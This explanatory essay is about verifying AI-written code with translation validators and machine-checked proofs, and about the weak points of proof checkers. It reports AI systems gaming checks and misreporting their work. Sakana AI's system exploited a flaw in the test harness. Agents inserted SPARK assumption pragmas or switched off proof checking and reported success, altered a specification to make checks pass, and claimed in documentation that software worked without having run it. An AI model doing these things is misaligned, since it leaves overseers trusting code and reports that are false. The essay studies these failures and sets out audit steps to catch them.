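Nobody designed the order of instructions that CryptOpt produces, and there may be no reason for it except that it ran fastest when timed. A checker proved correct in Coq then compares the finished routine with the original mathematical program. On recent Intel processors, CryptOpt produced the fastest known code for the arithmetic of two widely used cryptographic systems, one used to protect web traffic and the other to protect Bitcoin.

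The assessor loses very little by not reading the code for these routines, because the specification is short and exact and the proved checker covers every input. But the routines suit the method unusually well, since each is one long sequence of instructions without loops. CryptOpt is strong evidence that code can come from an untrusted source, but it is only weak evidence that a checker could handle whatever changes an AI system might make to a large program.

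Language models usually work on more varied code, and researchers often check it with Alive2, a validator for LLVM's intermediate language. Nuno Lopes, Juneyoung Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and ran it on LLVM's own test programs, where they found 47 new bugs in a compiler that many people had tested for years. Alive2 needs no help from the compiler, and its designers tried hard to avoid false alarms, since compiler developers soon ignore a tool that raises them.

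To keep its work finite, Alive2 follows loops only up to a set number of passes. This gives *bounded equivalence*, which means that the two programs agree on every run that stays within the limit. Suppose a checker follows the sum function for at most four passes. It would accept this replacement:

```
if v <= 4: return v(v - 1)/2
else:      return 0
```

The replacement is very fast and wrong for every v above 4. A compiler is unlikely to produce it by accident, but a search process or a model trained to produce fast code that passes the check might well do so, which would make the limit a serious weakness.

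A limit on loop passes does not weaken the result if the validator proves that no run can exceed it. Sewell's tool does this for a loop that counts from 0 to 3. The solver first shows that a fifth pass is impossible, and then the tool compares the four passes one by one. For loops without a fixed limit, the tool uses a relation and induction, as in the example with x and y. Both methods prove full equivalence.

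LLM-Vectorizer, which Jubi Taneja, Avery Laird and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite loops so that one instruction processes several table entries at once. The rewritten loops ran between 1.1 and 9.4 times as fast as code from leading compilers. Alive2 verified 38.2% of the rewrites on a standard collection of loops. The others may still have been correct, because a checker can also run out of time or fail to find a proof. But an assessor who required a proof would have had to reject most of the rewrites, and even the accepted ones had only a bounded guarantee.

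Programs for graphics processors, called GPU kernels, are also difficult to check because many of them add long lists of fractional numbers, and computers round after each addition. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Changing the order of additions is one of the main ways to make these programs faster, so a checker that requires identical results would reject useful translations. The original program is therefore not a complete specification, because somebody must also specify how much the results may differ.

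Developers often fall back on tests that accept small numerical differences. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI used such tests on GPU kernels written by its system and announced very large speedups. Outside users found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the required work. The company then acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in the testing program. A validator that reads the code would have been harder to bypass than one that runs it, because it doesn't share memory with the program under test.

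### When the check fails

A validator that never accepts an incorrect translation must sometimes fail to accept a correct one, because no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

A refusal therefore has several possible explanations. If the solver returns input values, a developer can run both programs on them and see whether the results differ. Values like x = 3 in the sum loop instead describe a state in the middle of a run, which the program may never reach. If it can't reach that state, the developer needs to strengthen the relation. If the solver runs out of time, the developer learns nothing about the translation.

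The seL4 team usually changed something and tried again. It has dealt with known compiler defects by rearranging code, choosing a different version of GCC or switching off an optimization. It has also simplified source code that was correct but hard for the solvers. This works for one kernel controlled by a small expert team. A company with thousands of programs would need people who understand the validator to be available at short notice whenever a new release failed validation.

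A failed check is simpler to handle when an AI system has optimized existing code, because the developer can keep the original program and lose only the speedup. The low rate at which Alive2 verified rewritten loops is therefore tolerable when the optimization is optional. It would be a much bigger obstacle for a flight control program that needs the faster version to meet its deadlines.

Most of the work on a verified compiler comes before its first use. A validator avoids that initial work but has to check every executable, and its search methods need maintenance. During the 2013 project, each change of GCC version required some adjustment to the part that works out how the program uses temporary memory. If that part is out of date, the proof should fail, so an outdated search method delays the work without letting wrong code into the product.

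An AI system could reduce this work by supplying the relation along with the code, much as the Signal compiler supplied evidence to its validator. For the sum function, it would supply the two loops and the relation "r equals result, y equals x, and x is even". The validator would then only have to check the relation, and a bad relation could only make the check fail.

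## Accepting AI-written code with a machine-checked proof

When an AI system writes a new program, a validator has no older program to compare it with. The specification takes that place, and the work usually runs in a loop:

1. A person writes or approves the specification.
2. The AI writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. The proof checker goes through the proof and reports any step that fails.
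4. The AI changes the code or the proof and submits both again, until the checker accepts them.

Most rounds need no human involvement. The agents that wrote security software for Philipp sorted each failed step by its likely cause: a real bug in the code, a missing contract, or a solver that needed a hint. They tried simple repairs first, such as narrowing the range of a number, and gave the solver more time only when those failed.

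### Who may change what

The AI can safely write any part that the checker tests against something else. For example, the sum function's specification requires the result to equal v(v − 1)/2. To prove this, the AI has to find a statement that holds at the start of every pass through the loop. If it chooses "result is not negative", the checker rejects the proof because the statement, though true, is too weak to yield the formula. If it chooses "result equals x²", the checker rejects the proof because the statement is false after the first pass. In either case, the AI only has to try again.

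The specification has no such protection. If the AI replaces the formula with "the result is not negative", the weak statement is enough for the proof to pass, and a program that always returns 0 passes too.

| Part of the delivery | Who may change it | Effect of a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AI | The proof fails |
| Statements about loops, helper theorems | AI | The proof fails |
| Required results, and the definitions they use | Person | A wrong program can pass |
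| Conditions on the inputs | Person | The proof can leave out inputs that matter |
| Assumptions, and code excluded from the proof | Person | The proof can have gaps |

A harmful change need not look like cheating. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, describes a case from a system that researchers at Amazon and MIT built. A user wanted a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1 and in which each later number is the sum of the three before it, but typed n − 4 instead of n − 3:

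f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) + f(n − 4)

For n = 3 this requires f(−1), which doesn't exist, so the specification failed its check. Instead of correcting the typo, the language model added a rule that f(3) = 1, after which everything passed. The altered sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, but the user wanted 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4. The error was found only because the system also translated the formal version back into plain language. An AI that cannot satisfy a specification should report the problem to the person responsible for the specification and leave the text unchanged.

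Philipp's project did not separate the roles so strictly. The agents wrote the contracts too, and Philipp reviewed them against the published standards. The exception was a hash map, a kind of lookup table, whose specification and code were both human-written.

### The argument for not reading the code

Kleppmann and de Moura both start with the weaknesses of the alternatives to proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura points to Heartbleed, an error in the security library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review. Tests are also inadequate if the AI optimizes for passing them. Anthropic's agents built a 100,000-line C compiler that could compile a working Linux system, but according to de Moura, it also contained hard-coded values whose only purpose was to satisfy its tests.

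Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter who wrote a proof. De Moura adds that proof helps against an attacker who has tampered with a model's training, because the specification defines correct behavior independently of the model.

Finally, Kleppmann reasons that for most software, the bugs cost less than a proof as laborious as seL4's would. If AI makes proofs cheap, they will cost less than the bugs, and people can ignore AI-written code as they ignore the output of their compilers.

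The point about review is well supported. Heartbleed let attackers read past the end of a block of memory, and even a proof limited to memory errors would have excluded it. The comparison with compilers is weaker. A C program determines nearly all of its executable's visible behavior, which leaves a correct compiler little freedom, but most specifications determine far less. If the specification is only "never crashes", the program may compute anything. Kleppmann's comparison works best when the specification is as complete as a program, such as when a slow, simple version serves as the specification for a fast one.

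Kleppmann acknowledges that the hard part would become defining the specification correctly. He expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, though subtleties could be lost. The n − 4 case shows both the risk and the benefit.

### Whether a proof can be gamed

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is right if the specification is fixed and the checker is sound. A program that only stores the answers to its tests cannot be proved correct for all inputs. But agents have found ways to pass the checker without proving what a person asked for.

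One of Philipp's agents could not finish the proofs for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. It inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes SPARK's prover take a statement as true, and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade the command for this purpose. The agent then began marking code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes it from the proof. Philipp could not ban this automatically because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. An AdaCore engineer's agent similarly failed to prove its code and marked the failed checks as justified. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, by a CertiRocq developer, warns that models may also silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

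These tricks are easier to detect than a program built only to pass its tests. Such a program can store the expected answers anywhere in thousands of lines of code, while an added assumption contains a known keyword. A weakened theorem has no such keyword, but comparing it with the approved text will reveal the change.

The harder problem arises when an AI reads a program, describes it in another language and proves things about the description. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this description an interpretation of the program, which may omit an error path without affecting the proof. Both work for a company that sells verification, but they cite independent evidence. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but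 had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

A description can also leave out the limited size of a computer's integers, as the informal argument about the sum function did. In an example from Vojdani, a tool proved that a function for the absolute value never returns a negative number, but Java's version returns the input −2,147,483,648 unchanged. Comparing the two versions on 1,000 inputs revealed the difference.

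Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what, uses this kind of comparison on a large scale. De Moura lists it among the systems that companies have verified with Lean. Vojdani points out that the proofs cover a model of Cedar, not the Rust code that customers run. Amazon tests that code against the model on millions of generated inputs. Writing the proofs exposed 4 bugs in one component, and the tests exposed another 21. Cedar's developers therefore have good evidence about the Rust code, but it comes from proof and testing together.

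### Proofs that code cannot crash

Proving properties of the compiled code avoids the gap between model and program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed generated data to a library and check for crashes. Each test has a simple requirement that the program end normally. Anthropic turned this requirement into a statement about every input below a size limit, and Claude had to prove it in Rocq. Because the tests were already in use, Claude had little room to choose an easier requirement.

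EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of proofs covering 239 test programs. The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program ends without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They don't cover library functions that the test programs never call.

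The proofs are far too long to read, at about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A typical executable had 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

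Those repairs are strong evidence that trying to prove code correct finds errors that years of testing can miss. But the proof for a repaired library applies only to the repaired version. The proofs also concern RISC-V executables, so compiling the same library for an x86 laptop produces a different executable without a proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 used AI models and expert guidance to produce a proof about a complete x86 Linux program. They aim to make the method reusable.

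Much of Philipp's collection has the same kind of guarantee, though for source code. As with the SSH component, the agents proved that the software for private networks and encrypted web connections is free of run-time errors, but not that it follows its protocols.

### Proofs of what code computes

For some of the simpler components, Philipp's agents also proved that the code computes the right function. They did this for the standard hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, for the AES cipher, and for X25519, a common method of agreeing on keys. All the post-quantum methods, including ML-KEM, are proved only to be free of run-time errors.

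This difference shows in the number of proof obligations per line of code. The hash map has 5,039 obligations for 1,800 lines, or nearly three per line, because its specification describes what it should store and return, and each part of that description adds something to prove. The client for encrypted connections and chat has 3,496 obligations for 15,000 lines, or about one for every four lines. Obligations per line are therefore a rough sign of how much somebody has specified, while the headline total of 49,280 mostly reflects the size of the project.

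The conversion of the zlib compression library to Lean has a theorem about results. For any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Claude wrote the program and the proof with little human guidance. The theorem sounds nearly complete, but this pair of functions would also satisfy it:

```
compress(data, level):   return data
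decompress(data):        return data
```

The output is no smaller than the input, and no other program could read it as a zlib file. The theorem doesn't cover decompressing files made by other programs, handling damaged files, or running time. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, which gave the developers separate evidence about the format. They also proved results about several parts of the compression method.

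The AI added the 1-gigabyte limit because it needed to bound a counter that its proof relied on. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. It does little harm here, since anyone reading the theorem can see it, but it restricts the inputs in a way no customer requested. In a program that backs up large disks, it could exclude the most important files.

A proof against the published format would rule out the pair of functions above. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To test the description, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and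 the roughly 850 others involved known edge cases. The comparison is useful because it tests the description against an interpreter that people already rely on.

*A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes software that agents built for encrypted web connections, with more complete proofs than Philipp's. The code follows a precise description of the protocol's states. The agents also proved facts about that description, including that a client and server that agree on the messages they exchanged will agree on the secret key. They did not prove that an eavesdropper cannot learn the key.

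The CertiRocq proof covers one compiler step, which rewrites programs into a simpler form. The specification requires the rewritten program to behave like the original. The first version of the theorem did not cover programs that never stop, so it did not establish full semantic preservation. The developer later had AI models extend the proof to those programs.

The table shows how much of each system has a proof about its results.

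| System | Proof about results | Proof against crashes only | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp's collection, 77,700 lines | The hash map (2% of the code), and parts of the cryptographic library and certificate software | The protocol programs (33%), and the rest of the library and certificate software | Random numbers, network connections |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 239 test programs | Only what the tests' own assertions check | All 239 | Larger inputs, multithreading |
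| zlib in Lean | The round trip, for data under 1 gigabyte | None | The part that reads ZIP archives |
| CertiRocq | One step of the compiler | None | Other steps, which have separate proofs or none |

The cryptographic library and certificate software make up the other 65% of Philipp's code. Each contains both kinds of proof, and the published line counts don't separate them.

### Faults that turned up after the proof

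People later found errors in these projects that the proofs did not cover. For example, FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method, comes in several sizes. An agent wrote a routine that always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The routine passed every proof, and the smallest version also passed its published test cases. Only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

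A machine-checked proof can also miss timing leaks. De Moura describes a hypothetical security library whose running time depends on a secret key, so an attacker who measures it could learn something about the key. Requiring a proof of constant running time would catch this, but someone has to specify that requirement in a language that can express it. Philipp's proofs could not express it, so the agents measured the running time with two testing tools.

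*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the zlib conversion overnight to look for errors. The experimenter had first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code.

It did find two other faults. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. That code used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Given an extremely large size, the runtime reserved about 23 bytes of memory and then tried to read far more data into them. It affected every version of Lean at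 the time.

The lack of memory errors in 105 million runs is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the round-trip theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even one with no theorems, and the agent gave much of the credit to the language. A bug that returned slightly wrong data would make the theorem false without causing a memory error.

Tests caught the errors in FrodoKEM, the archive reader and the runtime, as they had caught the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH component. This suggests that, after a proof, an assessor may do better to turn next to independent tests than to read the proved code. Careful reading might also have found these errors, since none of the projects tried it systematically.

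### How much work AI saves

Philipp estimates from one comparison that using the agents cut human working time by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to implement FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It also doesn't measure the effort of proving what the code computes, since neither version of FrodoKEM included such a proof.

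The CertiRocq proof is better evidence about difficult proofs, but the developer had already published a proof for a similar compiler step and told the model to use the same technique. During the 96 hours, the developer chose which part to prove next and explained the reasoning in ordinary language when the model got stuck, but wrote none of the 7,800 lines. In another project, a model turned a 45-page handwritten proof into 4,400 lines of checked proof over a weekend and found a small error in the original.

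AI also makes proofs easier to maintain. A proof can stop working when its tools change, even if nobody has touched the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes seven-year-old SPARK code that the latest prover could no longer verify. An agent repaired the proof in about an hour, which would have taken days by hand. Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells the prover, but the repaired code is public.

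Success rates on benchmarks vary with the task. Philipp cites Marmaragan, a 2025 system that added annotations to existing Ada code and completed the proofs for 50.7% of its test programs. A year later, Philipp's agents completed every module they attempted, although Philipp chose the modules and most needed only the weaker proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that another agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% passed Lean's basic checks but only 60.5% had the right meaning. The gap between these figures matters more to an assessor than either figure, because the checker cannot detect when a valid statement has the wrong meaning.

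Proofs that are easier to produce also make it practical to use code that nobody intends to read. zkSecurity describes a project in which agents write RISC-V assembly code, with proofs in Lean and no version in a higher-level language. The programs run inside systems that publish cryptographic evidence of a calculation without revealing its data. When something goes wrong in such a system, the public information is mostly meaningless numbers, and finding the cause may be impossible. Readable code would help less than usual after a failure, so the developer relies on proof to prevent failures.

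### Checks before accepting a delivery

An assessor who receives AI-written code with a proof can do the following without reading most of the code:

1. Ask for a list of modules with the property proved for each, any limits on the inputs, and the code that the proof leaves out.
2. Compare the specification with the copy that a person approved before the AI started, including every definition it uses. Send any difference back to that person, even if it is only a size limit.
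3. Search for commands that add assumptions or switch off checking. In SPARK these include `pragma Assume`, `pragma Annotate` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, as `Admitted` does in Rocq. Somebody should approve each use that remains.
4. Run the checker again on a clean copy, with the stated versions of the tools. An AI's report of success is not enough. Vojdani found that Claude had written in a project's documentation that the software worked without having run the demonstration.
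5. Confirm that the proof is about the delivered artifact. For a proof about an executable, compare the two files byte for byte. For a proof about a model, ask for tests that compare the model with the real program.
6. Try to satisfy the specification with a useless program, such as one that returns its input unchanged.
7. Run tests that the AI did not write. Use published test cases for every setting that the software supports, and connect it to independent programs where it has to communicate with others.
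8. Fuzz the unproved parts, starting with those that read files or messages from strangers.

If the comparison in step 2 or the search in step 3 finds an unapproved change, the assessor should refuse the delivery, because the checker may have verified something other than what the customer requested. The assessor need not refuse a delivery whose proof shows only that the program won't crash, but then needs other evidence that the program computes the right results.

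## Checking what a proof assumes

Running a proof checker again confirms that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the checker, the hardware model and any unproved code. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides it into formal models, components without a model, and tools that check proofs. An auditor needs a finer division, because each layer calls for a different check:

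| Layer | Check | How a fault shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker and axioms | List the axioms, and run the proof through independent, up-to-date checkers | One checker rejects what another accepted, or somebody proves a contradiction |
| Models of the language and the hardware | Run random programs on the real machine and compare the results with the model | The real result differs from the predicted one |
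| Unproved code around the proved part | List it, read it and feed it unusual inputs | Crashes, garbled messages, or wrong results from rarely used features |
| Build tools | Submit a program that should fail, and stop the prover halfway | The tools report success |
| Operating conditions | Duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes, use up the memory | The system stops or loses data, though it passed its normal tests |

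The specification belongs to the trusted base too, and the checks for it are mutation, examples and human review.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted in 2001), argued that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. A proof concerns a mathematical model, in which an abstract machine follows its rules by definition. A program runs on a physical machine, and only observation can show whether that machine follows the same rules. For example, a proof can show that the sum function returns 10 for the input 5, but if a memory fault flips the last binary digit, the computer returns 11 even though the theorem is still true.

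The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them replied in a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was never to give an absolute guarantee. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) attacks the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is always true, the proof takes one step, even for a program that runs on real hardware. This refutes the claim in its most general form, but it doesn't help an assessor, because every program meets such a specification. In a second message, Ladkin takes up a more useful distinction from an earlier reply to Fetzer, between a property of a program, what people know about that property, and how confident they are. A proof can greatly increase their confidence without making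 it complete.

Fetzer later pointed out that the original article had allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that reading, the two sides disagree much less. Engineers, for example, calculate the load on a bridge with a mathematical model and still test the steel. The warning about models still applies. The blogger egdaylight complains that verification researchers still write about "a program" when they mean a mathematical representation of one. An assessor can accept Fetzer's premise and still rely on proofs, provided somebody has looked for differences between the model and the machine.

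### Bugs in proof checkers

A *soundness bug* in a proof checker lets someone prove a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, called these bugs rare but not unknown. In 2026, AI models made them much easier to find.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that a simple calculation always reaches 1 whatever number it starts from. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, failed to inspect one argument in certain type definitions. An independent checker called nanoda did inspect that argument, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof relied on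 both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), advised users to update nanoda as well.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt independent checking. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. None of these mistakes came from proofs that anyone had relied on.

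The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda rejected both known exploits of one bug but accepted a false proof that used another. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, so it did not affect checkers built without that runtime. The checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its developer had copied the official kernel's method for those types. A second checker therefore helps most if it shares little code with the first.

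Since October 2026, Lean users have been able to check a proof with the official kernel and four other checkers by running one command, `lake check --paranoid` (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of that kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche give a wrong result. A version written in Rust, con-ron, guards against this, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages.

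Rechecking takes little time for most projects. Con-leche rechecks Lean's main mathematical library, which is 2.5 million lines long, in about 100 seconds. But the current method does not scale to the largest AI-written proofs, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

How much an assessor needs these extra checks depends on where the proof came from. The three bugs fixed in Lean 4.34.0 required specially constructed input, which ordinary source code does not produce. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to. An honest team is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a stranger could exploit one on purpose, as could an agent rewarded only for passing the checker.

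Other proof assistants have similar problems. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an average of one critical bug a year for Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit such a bug by accident, since the resulting error would also have to escape code inspection and testing.

Axioms need to be checked separately because the proof checker accepts them without proof. CompCert uses three standard axioms, including the rule that every statement is either true or false, and logicians have shown that the three do not lead to a contradiction. But a typing error can easily produce an axiom that does lead to one. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a developer who means to assume that there is a whole number that is at least 0 and less than 10, but types 0 in place of 10. No such number exists,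 so the axiom could be used to prove any statement, including false ones. A developer can rule out such a contradiction by proving that at least one value meets the description.

Rocq (formerly Coq) has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, but VulnCheck, a security firm, warns that the list can omit an unsafe step. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the file containing that step, so an assessor should run both.

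### Where CompCert's proof meets the machine

Most of the serious faults that Monniaux and Boulmé describe in CompCert were near the end of compilation, where proved code passes its output to unproved code. Some of these faults were in a version of the compiler modified for the KVX processor.

One fault was in the model of a special load instruction on the KVX processor. The instruction returns 0 for an invalid address, where an ordinary load would stop the program. The developers modeled it as returning 0 for every address outside the program's own blocks of memory. But the processor treats a whole page of memory as valid, and a page can extend beyond a block, so the instruction may return whatever is stored just past the block's end. All the proofs had succeeded with the wrong model. The developers corrected it by allowing the result to be any value.

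CompCert's proved part also produces shorthand such as "copy this block of memory", which unproved code expands into real instructions. For one kind of copy, that code wrongly tested whether two registers were the same, so the compiler could produce wrong instructions without warning on four types of processor. Other unproved code, which prints the instructions as text, printed the inputs of some combined multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. The fault went unnoticed because programs seldom use those instructions.

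Other mistakes did no harm at the time. CompCert lists the registers that each expansion overwrites. Several entries were wrong, but the compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers. If a new optimization did keep important values there, its proof would still have succeeded, but the compiled programs could have failed. An assessor should therefore repeat the audit when the proved part changes, even if the unproved part stays the same.

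By contrast, Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no wrong output caused by extraction, the unproved step that turns CompCert's Coq code into a runnable program. A user can avoid some of the risk by not using CompCert's unproved extensions. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), Framatome's reactor control software uses none of them.

Random testing (fuzzing), such as Csmith's, is the main check on models and unproved code. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Keel has a correctness proof, but its developers still fuzzed it to test whether the compiled C code behaved on a real machine as their model of C predicted. They also fuzzed an older, unproved checker for the same job and compared the two. Fuzzing exposed five bugs in the older checker, including two that no other method had found.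 Some inputs, the smallest 180 bytes long, made it read from an invalid address.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched three research systems for faults. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data in agreement on several computers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The search took more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

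| Place | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is the study's best evidence for the value of proof, because these protocols are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs are much larger and have many more users.

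Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Most came from a false assumption about operating conditions. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Verdi could also run out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The failing function came from proved code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

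The connecting code and similar interfaces usually totaled only a few hundred lines, so an assessor can read every line. IronFleet had the fewest unproved parts and no bugs of this kind.

Its build tool had a more alarming fault. The tool stopped reading the prover's output at "0 errors" and missed a second message reporting the crash. The prover was crashing because the package included libraries for the wrong type of processor, so the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. Submitting a deliberately wrong program would have exposed the fault in minutes.

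Translation validators need testing too. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe a way to test one of them, Alive2. They generate a random function, change it slightly, and run both versions. If the results differ, Alive2 must not accept the pair as equivalent.

The editor's display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines with Lean's blue checkmarks beside them. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel. An assessor should run the checker separately rather than rely on the marks in an editor.

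### Adding up the risks

A rough calculation can show which layer deserves the most work. The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the chance of a wrong specification is 2%, the chance of a failed assumption about the machine or the surrounding code is 0.5%, and the chance of a checker fault is 0.01%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is at most

2% + 0.5% + 0.01% = 2.51%

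This upper limit holds whether or not the faults are related, because adding the figures counts every case with a fault at least once and a case with two faults twice. If the faults are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9999, or about 2.50%. Even if the faults are related, the chance cannot be below 2%, which is the chance of a wrong specification alone.

| Improvement | Upper limit on the risk |
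|---|---|
| None | 2.51% |
| A perfect checker | 2.50% |
| No failed assumptions | 2.01% |
| Half as many wrong specifications | 1.51% |

Given these figures, a better checker hardly helps. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of it in Lean, where subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. This version required only that a difference of this kind be 0, not that the two primes add up to the even number. The primes 3 and 3 therefore met the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it proved was true, although that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

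The calculation can overstate the danger because it gives the chance that something in the trusted base is wrong, not the chance that the program fails. As Fonseca and colleagues point out, a wrong specification or a faulty checker does harm only if the code also contains a bug that the fault hides. If one wrong specification in ten hides a bug, the 2% falls to 0.2%. Failed assumptions, at 0.5%, then become the largest risk, because a single bug in unproved code can cause a failure by itself. The need for two matching errors gives less protection when one AI system writes both the specification and the code, since it may make the same mistake in both.

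The sum can also understate the danger because it covers only the faults on the list, so a forgotten one counts as zero. A probability of 0.01% may be a fair guess for a checker fault that somebody triggers by accident, but it is too low when an attacker or an AI system is searching for one. Anyone who knows of a bug in an outdated checker can exploit it every time. Such a bug also affects every product whose proof went through that checker, whereas a wrong specification usually affects only one product.

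### Timing and information leaks

Most correctness theorems concern results, so they leave out how long a program takes and what an observer can learn from it. This function compares a guess with a secret key:

```
same(guess, key):
    for each position i:
        if guess[i] is not key[i]: return false
    return true
```

A function can check a guess against a secret key by comparing them one digit at a time. A proof that it returns true exactly when the two are equal will succeed. But the function stops at the first wrong digit, so a guess with more correct digits at the start takes longer to check. An eight-digit key has 100 million possible values, but an attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the digits one by one, with at most ten guesses for each, or 80 in all.

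The usual remedy is to compare every position before answering. Compilation may undo this, because even CompCert's theorem would allow an optimization to restore the early exit. The processor can also leak information, for example by reading recently used data faster. An assessor of cryptographic code should therefore ask for evidence about the finished executable on the intended processor, not only about the source.

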